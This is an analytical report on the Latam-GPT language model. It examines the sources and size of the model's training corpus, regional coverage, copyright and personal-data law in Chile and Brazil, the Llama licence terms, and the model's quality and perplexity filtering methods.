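The first reading is almost impossible because the collection includes Wikipedia entries. The second would require nearly every document to be a book or a long thesis, so much of the 297 billion tokens probably came from outside the 3 million documents. The third is plausible for a mix of books, theses, articles and judgments.

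The fourth uses the more than one billion documents that the Data Observatory says it processed. Four pages is a reasonable length for a web page, and only web crawls are likely to supply that many documents. Most plausibly, then, the 3 million documents are a curated collection, largely from partners, and most of the 8 terabytes came from the web. The project has not confirmed this inference, which is based on rounded figures.

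AFP reported that Latam-GPT uses "millions of data points" from Latin America, but the term "data point" has no fixed meaning for a language model. It could naturally mean a token, because the model makes a prediction at every one, but there are hundreds of billions of tokens. Only the documents number in the millions, so AFP's figure is probably the 2.6 million that Rivero gives or the "nearly 3 million" in Context. The comparison with "millions of books" is correct for the 8 terabytes, which would fill about 13 million of García's 300-page books, while the training corpus would fill about 1.9 million.

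### How much came from partners

In the ILIA report, CENIA contrasts its partnerships with the mass scraping of websites behind many other models, and says the partnerships brought in more than 8 terabytes. Other figures in the same case study contradict this, putting the partners' contribution at just over 900 gigabytes, about 11 per cent of the 8 terabytes. Partners supplied 200 billion of the 4.5 trillion tokens, or about 4 per cent, and the rest is what García calls "web and collaborative data".

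Even so, the partnerships yielded far more than the original goal of 100 gigabytes. Their data could also make up a much larger share of the training corpus than of the stock, because CENIA chose what to keep.

Meta had probably already trained Llama on a large part of the public web, including Wikipedia. Florez argues in the ILIA report that much of Latam-GPT's text is not on the public web and that other models have therefore not used it. This may well be true of archives and library holdings, but it can't be true of text from Common Crawl, which any developer can download. More training on web pages Llama had already seen could still strengthen what it had learned about the region, but would add fewer new facts than text from outside the web.

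Three assumptions give a rough range for the partners' share of the 297 billion tokens:

- CENIA used all 200 billion tokens from partners. Their share is then 200 ÷ 297, or about 67 per cent.
- Half of the partners' text survived cleaning, and CENIA used all of that. The share is about 34 per cent.
- CENIA drew from the whole stock without favouring partners. The share is about 4 per cent, or 13 billion tokens.

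The lowest estimate is hard to believe, because the team had gone "door to door" for this text, in the ILIA report's words, and had good reason to favour it over web pages. The highest would require almost none of the text to be lost, but institutional collections tend to contain badly scanned pages, duplicates and tables. If Context's 70 billion tokens were the usable text from partners, their share would be about 24 per cent. A share between a fifth and a half seems a reasonable guess.

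New partners could raise the figure, since García gave the 200 billion when the project had little more than half of its eventual 75 institutions. But the ILIA report also gives "200 billion training tokens" for the whole model, without mentioning partners. The report may have misapplied García's figure, or the project may at one stage have intended to train only on partner text.

Repetition probably does not distort the estimate much, because Florez's slides list one epoch (one pass through the training text) for the 300 billion tokens. However, a team can still include extra copies of a favoured source in the mixture.

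The slides also divide the training text into a "general blend" of 240 billion tokens and a 60-billion-token blend of high-quality text and question-and-answer material. Neither label identifies where the text came from, so the general blend could be mainly library books or mainly web pages. The slides describe experiments that replayed science and mathematics text to preserve Llama's existing knowledge. If the final run did the same, part of the 297 billion tokens is unrelated to Latin America.

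### The balance between countries

The card lists Brazil, Puerto Rico and the 18 Spanish-speaking countries of the Americas, 20 entries in all. It does not give the amount of data for each, so a country may be listed because of a national archive or just a few thousand web pages.

According to Context, Brazil and Mexico contributed the bulk of the material. They have just over half of the people in the 20 places on the list (about 340 million out of 640 million), so their share of the corpus is roughly proportional to population if "the bulk" means about 55 per cent. If it means 80 per cent, the other 18 places supplied only a fifth of the text, despite having nearly half of the people. Document counts for individual countries, such as those that Soto gave WIRED in 2025, don't show how much text each country supplied, because a one-page ruling counts as much as a 300-page book.

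A model needs a certain number of mentions to learn a fact, however few people live in the country concerned, so proportion to population may not be the right target. Uruguay has about 3.4 million people, or half a per cent of the total population, and a strictly proportional corpus would give it about 1.6 billion tokens, compared with about 100 billion for Brazil. For the model to learn Uruguay's history as well as Brazil's, the corpus would need much more than a proportional share of text for Uruguay. The card mentions "regional diversity" as a criterion but does not explain how the team applied it.

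Partnerships cover fewer countries than the text does. TVR and TeleSemana both give 15 participating countries, so at least five of the 20 on the card have no partner. The number may be higher because some of the 15 may be outside Latin America, as were two of the 12 countries in García's earlier count. Euronews names Chile, Uruguay, Brazil, Colombia, Mexico, Peru, Ecuador and Argentina as examples of countries with supporting institutions. These eight have about four-fifths of the region's population, and none is in Central America or the Caribbean islands.

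For countries without a partner, the text must come from the web, Wikipedia or institutions elsewhere. These countries could gain the most from local archives because they have so little text online. Public sources can contain little material, as with the small number of Honduran articles used to build LatamQA. A corpus that relied on the web for such countries would repeat the imbalance it was meant to correct.

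Spain does not appear on the card, although Rivero describes the documents as coming from 20 Latin American countries and Spain, and Context mentions Spanish libraries and universities. CENIA may have removed the Spanish material before training, or the card may list only the countries the project set out to represent.

If the material stayed in the corpus, its effect depends on what it was. Spanish libraries and archives hold a great deal written in or about Latin America, especially from the colonial period, and a Peruvian novel from a library in Madrid would still add Latin American content. Modern text by Spanish authors would be less useful, since it could reinforce models' tendency to default to the Spanish used in Spain.

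The Caribbean is the clearest gap. CENIA presents Latam-GPT as a model for Latin America and the Caribbean, but the card lists only Cuba, the Dominican Republic and Puerto Rico among the islands. Haiti is missing, though it has about 12 million people, more than three times as many as Uruguay. Jamaica, Trinidad and Tobago, Guyana, Belize and the rest of the English-speaking Caribbean, which together have about 7 million people, are also missing.

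Language may partly explain Haiti's absence, since people there write mainly in French and Haitian Creole, which the model does not officially support. It does not explain Jamaica's absence, because English is one of the model's three languages. CENIA also had contacts there. Its AI index covers Jamaica, and in it CENIA thanks an associate dean at the University of the West Indies for helping. Some Caribbean text may have entered the corpus through the web crawls, but CENIA does not claim to have covered these countries. LatamQA probably leaves them out too, since its original questions are only in Spanish and Portuguese.

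## Permission to use the text and the terms of release

In August 2025 Alexandra García of CENIA told The World that Latam-GPT uses all its data with explicit permission. That is plausible for the text that partner institutions supplied, but almost certainly false for the corpus as a whole, because some of it came from web crawls, and crawling doesn't involve getting permission from the owners of pages.

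Latam-GPT's release is also less open than its usual label, "open source", suggests. Anyone can download the weights, but they must use them under a licence that Meta wrote, and CENIA has probably not yet published the training text.

### How the text came in

To train a model on a text, a developer has to copy it, usually several times, while downloading it, cleaning it and storing it as tokens. Copyright law generally reserves copying for the owner, so the developer needs either the owner's permission or a legal exception. The ways texts entered Latam-GPT's corpus differ in who gave permission, if anyone did.

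| Route | Who agreed | What may be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Agreements with partner institutions | The institution, or in some cases an individual | The authors' permission, if the partner holds copies but not the copyright |
| Text out of copyright | Nobody needs to | A legal basis for using any personal data in it |
| Openly licensed text, such as Wikipedia | The authors, in advance and for everyone | Compliance with conditions, such as crediting the authors |
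| Web crawls | Nobody, though site owners can tell a crawler to stay away | The permission of authors and site owners |
| Synthetic data | The developer of the model that wrote it, through its terms of use | The permission of people whose text trained that model |

Partner agreements offer the clearest permission, but a partner can license only the rights it holds. A newspaper often owns the copyright in its articles and can license them. A national library owns its copy of a novel by José Donoso, but the copyright belongs to Donoso's heirs until 2066, so the library could supply a scan but would have no right to license the text. University students usually keep the copyright in their theses and allow the university to put them online, but that permission may not cover training a model. CENIA has described its agreements only in general terms, so an outsider can't tell how the partners dealt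 with these limits.

Permission to train on a text is also separate from permission to republish it. A publisher might allow a model to be trained on its books but refuse to let anyone download them. CENIA has promised to publish the whole corpus, so it needs both permissions.

Open licences avoid this problem because they allow republication. Wikipedia's licence lets anyone reuse the articles if they credit the authors and release any adaptation on the same terms. Lawyers disagree about whether a model trained on the articles counts as an adaptation. The authors consented to reuse, but many did so years before large language models existed, so most people wouldn't consider that explicit permission for AI training.

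### Testing the claim of explicit permission

Gabriela Arriagada, who heads the project's ethics team, describes the data as García does. She told the Associated Press, in a report carried by WINK News, that Latam-GPT uses data from private sources obtained through alliances, plus synthetic data for under-represented areas. Her account does not mention data from the web. The ILIA report likewise criticises scraping for often lacking clear controls on permissions and rights.

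But in the same report García counts web data in the project's total, and Florez includes Common Crawl in the slides on the pretraining dataset. The most detailed evidence is the project's public Spanish dataset, *red_pajama_es_hq*. Its card, *RedPajama's High Quality Spanish subset*, lists 128.9 million documents and about 1.2 terabytes of data, all originally from 84 Common Crawl snapshots.

That is about the estimated size of the entire Corpus 1.0. The match is probably a coincidence, since the corpus also contains Portuguese, English and partner text, and CENIA may not have trained on this dataset. Still, the project had clearly prepared a large amount of crawled text.

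The card's licence note attributes an Apache 2.0 licence, which permits almost any use, to Together Computer, the US company that compiled RedPajama. But Together's own page for the dataset applies Apache 2.0 to the code and refers users to Common Crawl's terms for the data. Neither Together nor Common Crawl owns the web pages, so including a Chilean blogger's post in the dataset doesn't make it free to use.

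The project team seems to have known there was a risk. The note warns that US law may differ from the law in Latin American countries and gives a contact at CENIA for questions and complaints. The contact lets people object after their text has been used, which is useful but is not the same as giving permission.

The token counts also support this. Even if CENIA had used all 200 billion of the partners' tokens, about a third of the corpus would have had to come from elsewhere, unless partners who joined later supplied it.

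The claim is weaker still for the finished model, because Meta chose nearly all of its pretraining text. Thirteen authors sued Meta for training Llama on their books, which it had downloaded from pirate libraries. In June 2025 a US judge ruled for Meta, mainly because the authors had produced too little evidence of harm to the market for their books. The judge stressed that the ruling did not make such training lawful in general. CENIA had no say in Meta's choices, but Latam-GPT is built on Llama, and therefore on text that Meta used without its authors' consent.

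García may have meant only the text from local institutions, which The World describes in the sentence before. If so, the claim could well be true, at least as far as the institutions' own permission goes.

### The legal work by Datysoc

Datysoc, under Patricia Díaz, leads the project's legal work, mainly on copyright and the reuse of data for training. According to Soto and colleagues, the team took international advice and set rules on privacy, ownership and the use of donated data. The ethics team is responsible for ensuring the project respects the conditions partners attach to their text. Since June 2025, a group under Arriagada has worked only on compliance with the project's ethical standards. An anonymisation process also removes or changes personal details.

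The word "donated" suggests that partners received no payment for their text. The report doesn't specify whether a partner can later withdraw a text, or what would happen to a model already trained on it. A document is easy to delete from a corpus, but removing its effect from a model's 70 billion parameters may in practice require training the model again.

Díaz gives only one concrete example of managing legal risk, a database that the project derived from an openly licensed one. This is probably *red_pajama_es_hq*, because Latam-GPT's upload history for it on Hugging Face fits the publication date Díaz gives. Reusing a public dataset helps because other developers have already worked with it, anyone can inspect it, and its compiler is unlikely to object. It does not address objections from the original authors, and Díaz claims only that such solutions help to manage the risks.

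Díaz sees legal uncertainty across the region and thinks most countries' copyright laws have shortcomings in this area, though Cuba's is among the exceptions. People working on the problem internationally are looking for solutions that include fair payment for the use of data.

Datysoc works with the Latin American Alliance for Access to Knowledge, a network that campaigns for copyright exceptions for education, libraries and research. The network includes Karisma in Colombia, Vía Libre in Argentina and Derechos Digitales in Chile.

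### What Chilean copyright law allows

Chile's copyright law, Law 17.336 of 1970, protects a work for the author's lifetime and 70 years after their death. Pablo Neruda's poems therefore stay in copyright until 2043. The recent Chilean novels that ChatGPT failed to mention when CENIA's engineers asked for them are all protected too, so the books that would most help fix that failure are among the hardest to use legally.

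A reform in 2010 added a list of exceptions. Several come close to covering AI training, but none fits it well:

- **Temporary copies.** A user may make transient copies as part of a technical process. A corpus that a project stores for years and plans to publish is not transient.
- **Research and teaching.** The law permits "incidental and exceptional" use of a work for purposes such as criticism, teaching and research, as long as this does not amount to disguised exploitation. Copying millions of complete works is hard to describe as incidental.
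- **Libraries.** A non-profit library may digitise works in its collection and show them on its own terminals, but it has to prevent users from making electronic copies. Sending those files to CENIA would seem to break that condition.

The Chilean state owns the copyright in works that its officials produce as part of their jobs, although the head of a public body can release them into the public domain. A ministry can therefore give CENIA valid permission to use its own reports, which makes public bodies attractive partners.

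None of this shows that CENIA broke the law. Partner permission may cover much of the protected text, and a court could read the research exception broadly. CENIA also did part of the training, and therefore some of the copying, on Amazon's servers in the United States, where developers can argue "fair use", a flexible exception that Chile lacks. The law of the place where copying happens generally applies, so the copying of a single document could fall under several countries' laws.

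### The proposed exception for text and data mining

Text and data mining means analysing large amounts of text by computer, and AI training is its most disputed form. In 2026 the Chilean government tried to add a copyright exception for text and data mining to a large economic bill, known as the Reconstruction bill, the *megarreforma* or the *Ley Miscelánea*. Espinoza (2026) writes in *¿Es la IA una amenaza para la autoría artística?* that Article 8 would have changed the copyright law to let developers train models on protected works.

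On 8 July, El Mostrador's *La tercera vida de artículo sobre IA* (2026) reported that the finance minister, Jorge Quiroz, had promised a "third version" of the proposed article, while the Senate's finance committee had serious doubts about whether it would go into the bill. Two days later, the ministry's new amendments came out without it, according to *Hacienda no incluye polémica norma que vulneraba el derecho de autor* (Leiva, 2026).

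Rights holders objected that the article allowed people to use works without permission or payment. For example, a model trained on a small publisher's textbooks could produce competing material, and the publisher could not refuse the use of its books or share in the proceeds.

Rodrigo Durán, CENIA's executive director, took the other side in *Un esquema que ofrezca certeza jurídica al minimizar el riesgo de judicialización* (2026), arguing that reducing the risk of lawsuits could be the deciding factor in attracting investment to Chile. The column opens with the logician Kurt Gödel, whose fear of being poisoned led to his death, apparently as a warning that excessive caution can also do harm. Durán also argues that data mining doesn't threaten privacy, because the miner already has legitimate access to the text.

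The privacy argument is weak because a web page that a developer may legitimately read can still contain someone's medical history or home address. The investment argument is stronger, though it would apply mostly to commercial developers and does not settle who should pay authors.

Durán's column is also somewhat at odds with García's claim, because a project with explicit permission for all its text would gain little from an exception. But Durán was writing about Chile's AI industry in general and did not say that Latam-GPT needed the exception.

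The access-to-knowledge groups have campaigned for an exception narrower than Article 8, covering libraries, education and research. It would let a university study a million newspaper articles without giving every company the same right. Latam-GPT would be a difficult case even under this exception, because CENIA is a research centre but releases the model for commercial use.

In September two lawyers proposed another compromise. Maximiliano Santa Cruz, a former head of Chile's industrial property office, and Antonia Nudman of the firm az Tech spoke on Diario Financiero's *¿De quién es la obra?* (2026), where both urged Chile to regulate the matter "with urgency". *Abogados plantean que Chile debe regular “con urgencia” el uso de obras* (Zecchetto, 2026) reports that they favour exceptions for training without authorisation, subject to limits, oversight and, in certain cases, licences. Their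 appeal suggests that Chile had no rule on the subject at the time, and it appears to have still had none in December 2026.

Two other bills may affect the outcome. One is the 2023 AI framework bill, which is in the Senate. Corvalán (2026) reports in *Las advertencias que asoman con el giro del gobierno* that the science ministry was preparing to replace the bill's preventive, European-style approach with a more flexible one.

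The other bill would penalise people who get around technological protection measures, such as the digital locks on e-books. The Senate's economy committee approved it in principle by four votes to none, with one abstention, according to Senado de Chile's *A Sala proyecto que establece medidas tecnológicas de protección* (2026). Without a matching exemption, the law could stop a researcher from copying a locked e-book even if a future mining exception allowed the copying itself.

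### Personal data

Copyright permission doesn't settle whether a developer may use the personal details in a text. For example, a Buenos Aires court can allow CENIA to use its judgments, but the judgments may name victims, witnesses and children who never agreed to that use.

Chile's new data protection law, Law 21.719, is much stricter than the 1999 law it replaces. It creates an enforcement agency, strengthens people's rights to have their data corrected or deleted, and allows fines of up to 20,000 monthly tax units (roughly $1.5 million) for the most serious breaches. Congress set 1 December 2026 as the starting date. According to a Diario Financiero headline, the government introduced a bill in early September to postpone that date by a year. Unless Congress passed the bill in time, the new law now applies.

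CENIA trained the first version before that date, but it would still have to comply if it keeps personal data in the corpus, because storing data counts as processing it. Consent is only one of several legal grounds for processing personal data. The law also recognises a legitimate interest in processing data exclusively for historical, statistical or scientific purposes that serve the public interest. A public research project seems to fit this ground, but companies can build commercial products on the model, which makes it harder to show that the processing is exclusively for those purposes.

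The law does not cover properly anonymised text, so whether it applies to the corpus depends heavily on how well CENIA's anonymisation works. Publishing the corpus would make any failure more serious, because a name that the process missed would be hard to extract from the model's parameters, but anyone could find it by searching a downloadable file.

### How Brazil compares

Brazil was one of the two largest sources of text. Its 1998 copyright law also has no specific exception for text and data mining, so developers there face much the same uncertainty as in Chile.

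The two countries' proposals differ, though, and Chile's Article 8 offered developers far more freedom than Brazil's AI bill. The Brazilian bill, which the Senate passed in December 2024, would make developers disclose which protected works they used, let rights holders refuse such use, and require payment for commercial use. Research institutions, libraries, archives and schools could mine text without permission for non-commercial purposes. This is close to what Díaz describes, with payment for authors and protection for research.

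Brazil is ahead on personal data. Its data protection law has applied since 2020, and the data protection authority has already used it on AI training, so a project with a lot of Brazilian text can expect a regulator that knows the subject. In July 2024 the authority ordered Meta to stop training models on Brazilian users' posts. It lifted the ban at the end of August after Meta agreed to inform users and make it easier to opt out.

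### The licence on the weights

Latam-GPT's terms of release come from Llama. StudioRose95's copy of the model card and Featherless's listing for the official version both give the licence as the Llama 3.1 Community License. CENIA could not have chosen the terms freely, because Meta's licence also covers models that others make by modifying Llama.

For most users the licence is generous. It costs nothing, has no end date and allows commercial use, and Meta can terminate it only if the user breaks its terms. Its best-known restriction requires a separate licence for companies that had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released Llama 3.1, which no Latin American ministry will ever have to worry about. A ministry that wanted to adapt Latam-GPT for schools and share the result should look at other conditions:

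- **The name.** The name of any model it distributes must begin with "Llama", and the ministry must display the words "Built with Llama". This explains the unwieldy official name, Llama-3.1-70B-LatamGPT-SFT-1.0.
- **Forbidden uses.** Meta's acceptable use policy excludes, among other things, military applications and the operation of critical infrastructure. A school tutor would be fine, but software to control a state-owned power grid would not.
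- **Claims by other people.** The ministry must cover Meta's losses if a third party makes a claim over the ministry's use of the model. Public bodies often need special authority to accept an open-ended liability like this.
- **Lawsuits against Meta.** A user who sues Meta, claiming that Llama infringes its intellectual property, loses the licence. A university press that wanted to sue over its books could therefore cost its university the right to run Latam-GPT.
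- **Courts.** California law governs the agreement, and disputes go to courts there.

In the model card, CENIA also makes whoever builds a product responsible for filters, monitoring and usage rules, and excludes use in health, education, justice and other high-impact fields without additional controls. The project hopes to be useful in these same fields, and the October agreement with Microsoft provides for case studies in education, public services and health, according to TeleSemana. The restriction is compatible with that aim, but a small municipality would have to pay for the controls itself.

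### Whether "open source" is accurate

Linna (2026) calls Latam-GPT open source in *Chile launches open source AI model Latam-GPT*, published on a European Commission portal about open-source software. Rivero also uses the term, and the ILIA report describes the goal as an open-source base model.

Calling the model open source is wrong under the most widely accepted definition, which is maintained by the Open Source Initiative, a non-profit. That definition requires that a licence not discriminate between users or between purposes. Meta's licence limits use by very large companies and forbids some uses, so it fails this requirement. In 2024 the organisation published a separate definition for AI, which also requires the training code and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Latam-GPT doesn't yet offer that information.

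"Open weights" is the accurate term for Latam-GPT. Publishing the corpus and the code would make the project far more transparent, but the model would still be under Meta's licence.

A city council running a chatbot about rubbish collection will probably never notice these restrictions. They matter more for the model card's claim that Latam-GPT strengthens technological sovereignty. The region can run and modify the model on its own computers, which is a real gain over paying for access to ChatGPT, but it must follow terms that a US company set.

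### What CENIA has published

According to the model card, the corpus, a catalogue of data sources and a technical report would be published "soon". All three were probably still unpublished in autumn 2026, although the evidence is indirect.

| Item | Status | Licence |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Published in May 2026 | Llama 3.1 Community License |
| LatamGPT Corpus 1.0 | Promised; no sign of publication | None announced |
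| Data catalogue | Promised; no sign of publication | None announced |
| Technical report | Promised; no sign of publication | None announced |
| *red_pajama_es_hq* | Published by the end of 2024 | Card refers to Apache 2.0 |

The late-July list on the project's LatamGPT page covers only models, so a dataset could have been available elsewhere on Hugging Face. The OECD entry, updated on 23 September, still described the model and many of its resources as "intended to be openly available". That wording is vague, since the weights had been available for nearly four months. At the end of October, TeleSemana noted that the memorandum with Microsoft did not specify the terms on which third parties could access, modify or reuse the model. The Llama licence already sets some of those terms for the current version, but they could differ for later versions.

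It is also unclear how open the corpus will be. In slides, Florez promises an open training dataset, along with open code and tests. The ILIA report promises access for researchers, developers in the region, universities, public institutions and non-profit organisations. If that list is complete, it would exclude companies in Spain or the United States, and possibly journalists. Access on request would still allow independent checks, but the corpus would not be open data in the ordinary sense.

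CENIA has good reasons to take its time publishing the text. It may need to return to its partners for permission to republish, remove protected works that came from the web, and check again for personal data. A catalogue raises far fewer problems because it could list each source with its country, number of tokens and legal basis without reproducing the text.

Spain's ALIA-40b shows that it is feasible to name the datasets in a training corpus. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center trained the model from scratch, and the *ALIA-40b Model Card* reports a corpus of 9.37 trillion tokens in 35 European languages and code. The card lists the datasets in the corpus and their languages. Many of the largest come from web crawls, so the problem of consent remains. But a Catalan publisher can at least see which collections to search for its books, while a Peruvian publisher has no such list for Latam-GPT.

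ALIA's licence is also freer. The weights are under Apache 2.0, and the developers published all the training scripts and configuration files. They could do this because they didn't start from someone else's model. Training their own took more than thirty times as many tokens as CENIA used.

The missing documents also weaken two of the project's claims. Rodrigo Roa of the Data Observatory says the corpus follows the FAIR principles, that data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable, but outsiders cannot yet find or access it. Díaz considers transparency one of the project's greatest strengths, because access to the initial, filtered and refined datasets would help people understand and reproduce the training. That is a good argument for publishing them. Díaz adds that transparency helps persuade institutions to share their data, and partners who agreed on that basis have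 reason to ask when the datasets will be published.

### Criticism of openness and governance

Access Now, an international digital-rights organisation, has published two articles related to the project. In June, Giandana Gigena (2026) used the launch to ask, in *La receta para una inteligencia artificial con sabor latinoamericano*, what the region should prioritise in technology. Giandana Gigena (2026) was more pointed in November, objecting in *Gobernanza de datos en la era de la inteligencia artificial* that AI developers collect data from the web without compensating the communities that look after it.

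This applies to AI developers in general, but it describes the crawled part of Latam-GPT's text well. CENIA could fairly answer that it charges nothing for the model, so the communities that helped create it can use it. That is a better defence than a commercial developer could offer, but it is less convincing for people who can't afford the hardware to run a 70-billion-parameter model, or whose language the model doesn't support.

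Ulises Mejías, who studies digital inequality at the State University of New York, told The World that local data is not enough if a project reproduces the same economic and political structures. Mejías also warned that even a regional project can unintentionally erase communities with little presence in the media or universities. The partnership model makes this a serious risk because it relies on agreements that institutions with archives and legal departments can sign. An archive can also consent on behalf of people who never had a say in what it holds about them, a particular concern for Indigenous communities.

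In the same article, Sebastián Lehuedé of King's College London pointed out that Latin America already supplies minerals, energy and labour to the AI industry, but the people who provide them rarely take part in decisions. Latam-GPT raises a similar question about who decides on the next version, and whether the partners have a vote or are only credited on the website. The ILIA report describes teams for data, training and ethics, but no body through which the contributing institutions share control.

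Rivero, writing for Tech Policy Press, treats the model's openness as an advantage because it lets people experiment in areas that commercial companies neglect. The article does not examine the licence or access to the data. Rivero's main concern is whether the project will last politically. In 2009 the governments of the South American bloc UNASUR announced a fibre-optic network to reduce their dependence on internet routes through the United States, but political disagreements and a shortage of money stopped them from building it, and the bloc itself collapsed in 2019.

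Rivero acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect because Latam-GPT is much smaller and has a different structure. Latam-GPT also already exists, and people who have downloaded the weights can keep using them whatever happens to CENIA. The unpublished corpus is more vulnerable. Boric, who had presented the model in February, left office nine days after Rivero's article appeared, and the data might never be released if a later government or CENIA itself lost interest.

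## How the text was filtered, anonymised and supplemented

CENIA trained Latam-GPT on only a fraction of the text it had gathered, so how it selected that text matters a great deal. The project has explained one part of the process, the quality filter behind its public Spanish dataset (*red_pajama_es_hq*), in some detail. For the corpus itself, there are mostly general statements that the team cleaned, anonymised and classified the text.

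### The route of one document

In an invented example, a retired teacher on Chiloé, an island in southern Chile, writes a forty-page memoir full of neighbours' stories about sea spirits and shared meals. A provincial library scans it and gives the file to CENIA. A local website has already posted the same text.

Software first has to turn a scan into plain text by recognising the printed letters. It makes more mistakes on faded pages and unusual words. It might read *curanto*, a local dish of shellfish and meat cooked over hot stones, as *cuando* ("when"), especially if it corrects its output with a dictionary. CENIA has not described how it extracted text from partners' files.

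The next step is removing duplicates. Exact copies are easy to find, but scanning errors can make a library's copy of a text differ slightly from a website's. Developers usually catch near-copies by comparing short word sequences in two documents and deleting one document if most of them match. A strict threshold could delete distinct pieces of folklore, because two versions of a legend from neighbouring islands may share most of their wording. The ILIA report mentions filtering to prevent duplication, but does not give the method or the amount of text removed.

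The memoir would then be scored for quality, stripped of personal details and labelled by subject and country. This is a common order, though CENIA may have used another. Durán's slides from December 2025 include one headed "Data categorization (topics & countries)", and the 17 or so subject areas in StudioRose95's copy of the model card are probably close to the actual labels. The memoir could be labelled as mythology, food, or dialects and languages. It is unclear whether the country label refers to where a text came from or what it is about, so a thesis on Peru from a university in Madrid could be labelled as either Spain or Peru.

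The table separates what the project has documented from what it has only asserted.

| Step | Public Spanish dataset | Corpus 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Documented; other organisations did it | Not described |
| Removing duplicates | Partly documented | Asserted |
| Quality scoring | Documented, with public code | Asserted |
| Removing personal data | Not mentioned | Asserted |
| Subject and country labels | Not mentioned | Asserted, with a list of subjects and countries |
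| Adding synthetic data | Not mentioned | Asserted, without an amount |

The only figure for the scale of this work comes from Rodrigo Roa of the Data Observatory, who says in the ILIA report that the foundation processed more than one billion documents. He does not say how many were kept, or whether "processed" covers every step or only one. The public Spanish dataset could account for the whole figure, since it comes from RedPajama, which has about 1.8 billion Spanish documents after deduplication, according to Together Computer.

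People could not have read every document. At 30 seconds each, a billion documents would take one reader about 950 years without a break. Roa also mentions "hybrid validation", which may mean that people checked samples of the software's decisions, but the report does not define the term.

### The filter for educational value

The filter for *red_pajama_es_hq* follows the method of FineWeb-Edu, an English dataset that Hugging Face released in 2024. Latam-GPT's card for the Spanish dataset describes these steps:

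1. Llama 3.1 70B graded the educational quality of 550,000 sample documents.
2. The team trained a much smaller model, a classifier, to predict those grades from the text.
3. The classifier scored the entire Spanish collection from 0 to 5.
4. The team kept documents with a score of at least 2.5, which left 128.9 million.

The second step saves money. If the team started from all 1.8 billion documents, Llama graded only about one in 3,300 of them, the cheap classifier graded the rest, and the filter kept about 7 per cent of the collection. The threshold of 2.5 corresponds to the cut-off of 3 that FineWeb-Edu used, because scores of 2.5 or higher round to 3 or more.

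Under the original FineWeb-Edu instructions, a page earns its first point for containing some basic information on an educational subject, more for being coherent and useful in a classroom, and full marks for being suited to teaching in primary or lower secondary school. It earns no points for being Latin American. CENIA may have changed these instructions. If it kept them, the Chiloé memoir might score 1 or 2 and be filtered out, while a Spanish translation of an American biology lesson could easily score 4.

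A project with little money for computing has good reason to use such a filter anyway. Hugging Face found that models trained on FineWeb-Edu did better on tests of knowledge and reasoning than models trained on the same amount of unfiltered web text. The filter also probably removes far more advertising and machine-generated junk than memoirs.

This is the best available evidence of how the team judges web text, even if the dataset never went into Corpus 1.0. The team may have treated partners' text differently.

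The card reports no comparison between Llama's grades and those of human readers. *Judging Quality Across Languages* (2025) describes a more careful method. People first rated documents for educational value, and the researchers used those ratings to choose which large model should act as grader. They also tested whether their small classifiers worked in languages missing from the training examples, and whether models trained on the selected text improved. CENIA could run a similar test on varieties of Spanish by having readers in, say, Chile, Honduras and Spain grade the same few hundred pages.

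### Perplexity and WayraPPL

Perplexity is a different way to score text. It measures how poorly a language model predicts a passage, and it comes directly from the training penalty, −ln *p*. For a text of *T* tokens:

PPL = exp[ −(1/T) Σ ln p(token *t* | all earlier tokens) ]

A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

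A sentence that begins *Tomamos* ("we have") could continue with *café a las seis* ("coffee at six") or *once a las seis*. In most countries *once* only means "eleven", but in Chile it also means a light evening meal. The probabilities below are invented, and each word counts as one token.

| Continuation | First word | *a* | *las* | *seis* | Product | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *café a las seis* | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 5.6 |
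| *once a las seis* | 0.001 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.00001 | 17.8 |

For a sentence of four tokens, the perplexity is the product of the token probabilities raised to the power −1/4. The second sentence is good Spanish, but a single Chilean word makes its perplexity three times that of the first.

The effect shrinks in longer texts. If one token in a hundred is a hundred times less likely than its standard equivalent, perplexity rises by only about 5 per cent, compared with 58 per cent if one token in ten is. A perplexity filter is therefore unlikely to remove a newspaper article with an occasional regional word, but it may remove a transcript of people chatting in a market.

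Calculating perplexity with a large model is slow, because the model has to process every document. Omar Florez developed a small model to do this faster and presented it at a LatinX in AI event in December 2025 (Florez, 2025, *WayraPPL*). The model, WayraPPL, is named after the Quechua word for "wind". It has 55 million parameters and learned to imitate the perplexity scores that a Llama model with a billion parameters gives to text in Spanish, Portuguese and English.

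According to the abstract of *WayraPPL*, the small model can score 100 million documents in 0.94 days, compared with 10.3 days for the teacher, and needs a quarter of the memory. That works out at roughly 1,230 documents a second instead of 112. The tool's model card, LatamGPT's *Wayra Perplexity Estimator 55M*, is less consistent. It gives a speed of about 1,000 texts a second for the ordinary version, but also 28 hours for 100,000 texts, which would be about one a second. "100K" is probably a mistake for 100 million, which would take about 28 hours at the stated speed, close to the abstract's 0.94 days.

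WayraPPL's rankings have a Spearman correlation of 0.94 with the teacher's, where 1 would mean that both models put the documents in exactly the same order. This is high, but an overall figure can hide failures on a minority of documents. The correlation would also be about 0.94 if WayraPPL ranked 94 per cent of documents perfectly and put the other 6 per cent in random order. It would not reveal whether dialect-heavy texts were concentrated in that 6 per cent, and the abstract gives no separate results by country or type of text. Even a perfect correlation would show only that WayraPPL reproduced the teacher's rankings, including the effects of the teacher's weakness on text about Chilean meals.

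WayraPPL also accepts at most 512 tokens, about one page of a book by García's rule of thumb, and the example code on the card cuts off anything longer. The average document in *red_pajama_es_hq* is more than four times that length. A score based on the opening of a 300-page book would mostly reflect the title page and table of contents. Dividing books into pages and scoring each page would avoid the problem, but CENIA has not said whether it does that.

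Small models can still be useful for selecting training text. In *Perplexed by Perplexity*, Ankner, Blakeney and colleagues (2025) used a model of only 125 million parameters to do this. A 3-billion-parameter model trained on the selected text scored up to 2.04 points higher on average across their tests than one trained on unfiltered text, and matched its performance in up to 1.45 times fewer training steps.

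It is unclear whether WayraPPL removed anything from Latam-GPT's corpus. LatamGPT lists cleaning as one possible use, alongside ordering texts by difficulty during training, but does not describe applying it to Corpus 1.0. Florez's slides connect perplexity only with ordering. Misjudging a text does much less damage in ordering than in filtering, because the model still trains on the text.

### Dialect, speech and old spelling

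Both kinds of score come from Llama models, which were trained mostly on English text. According to Meta, text in other languages made up about 8 per cent of Llama 3's training mix. CENIA therefore relied on models that represent Latin America poorly to help choose the text for training Latam-GPT on the region.

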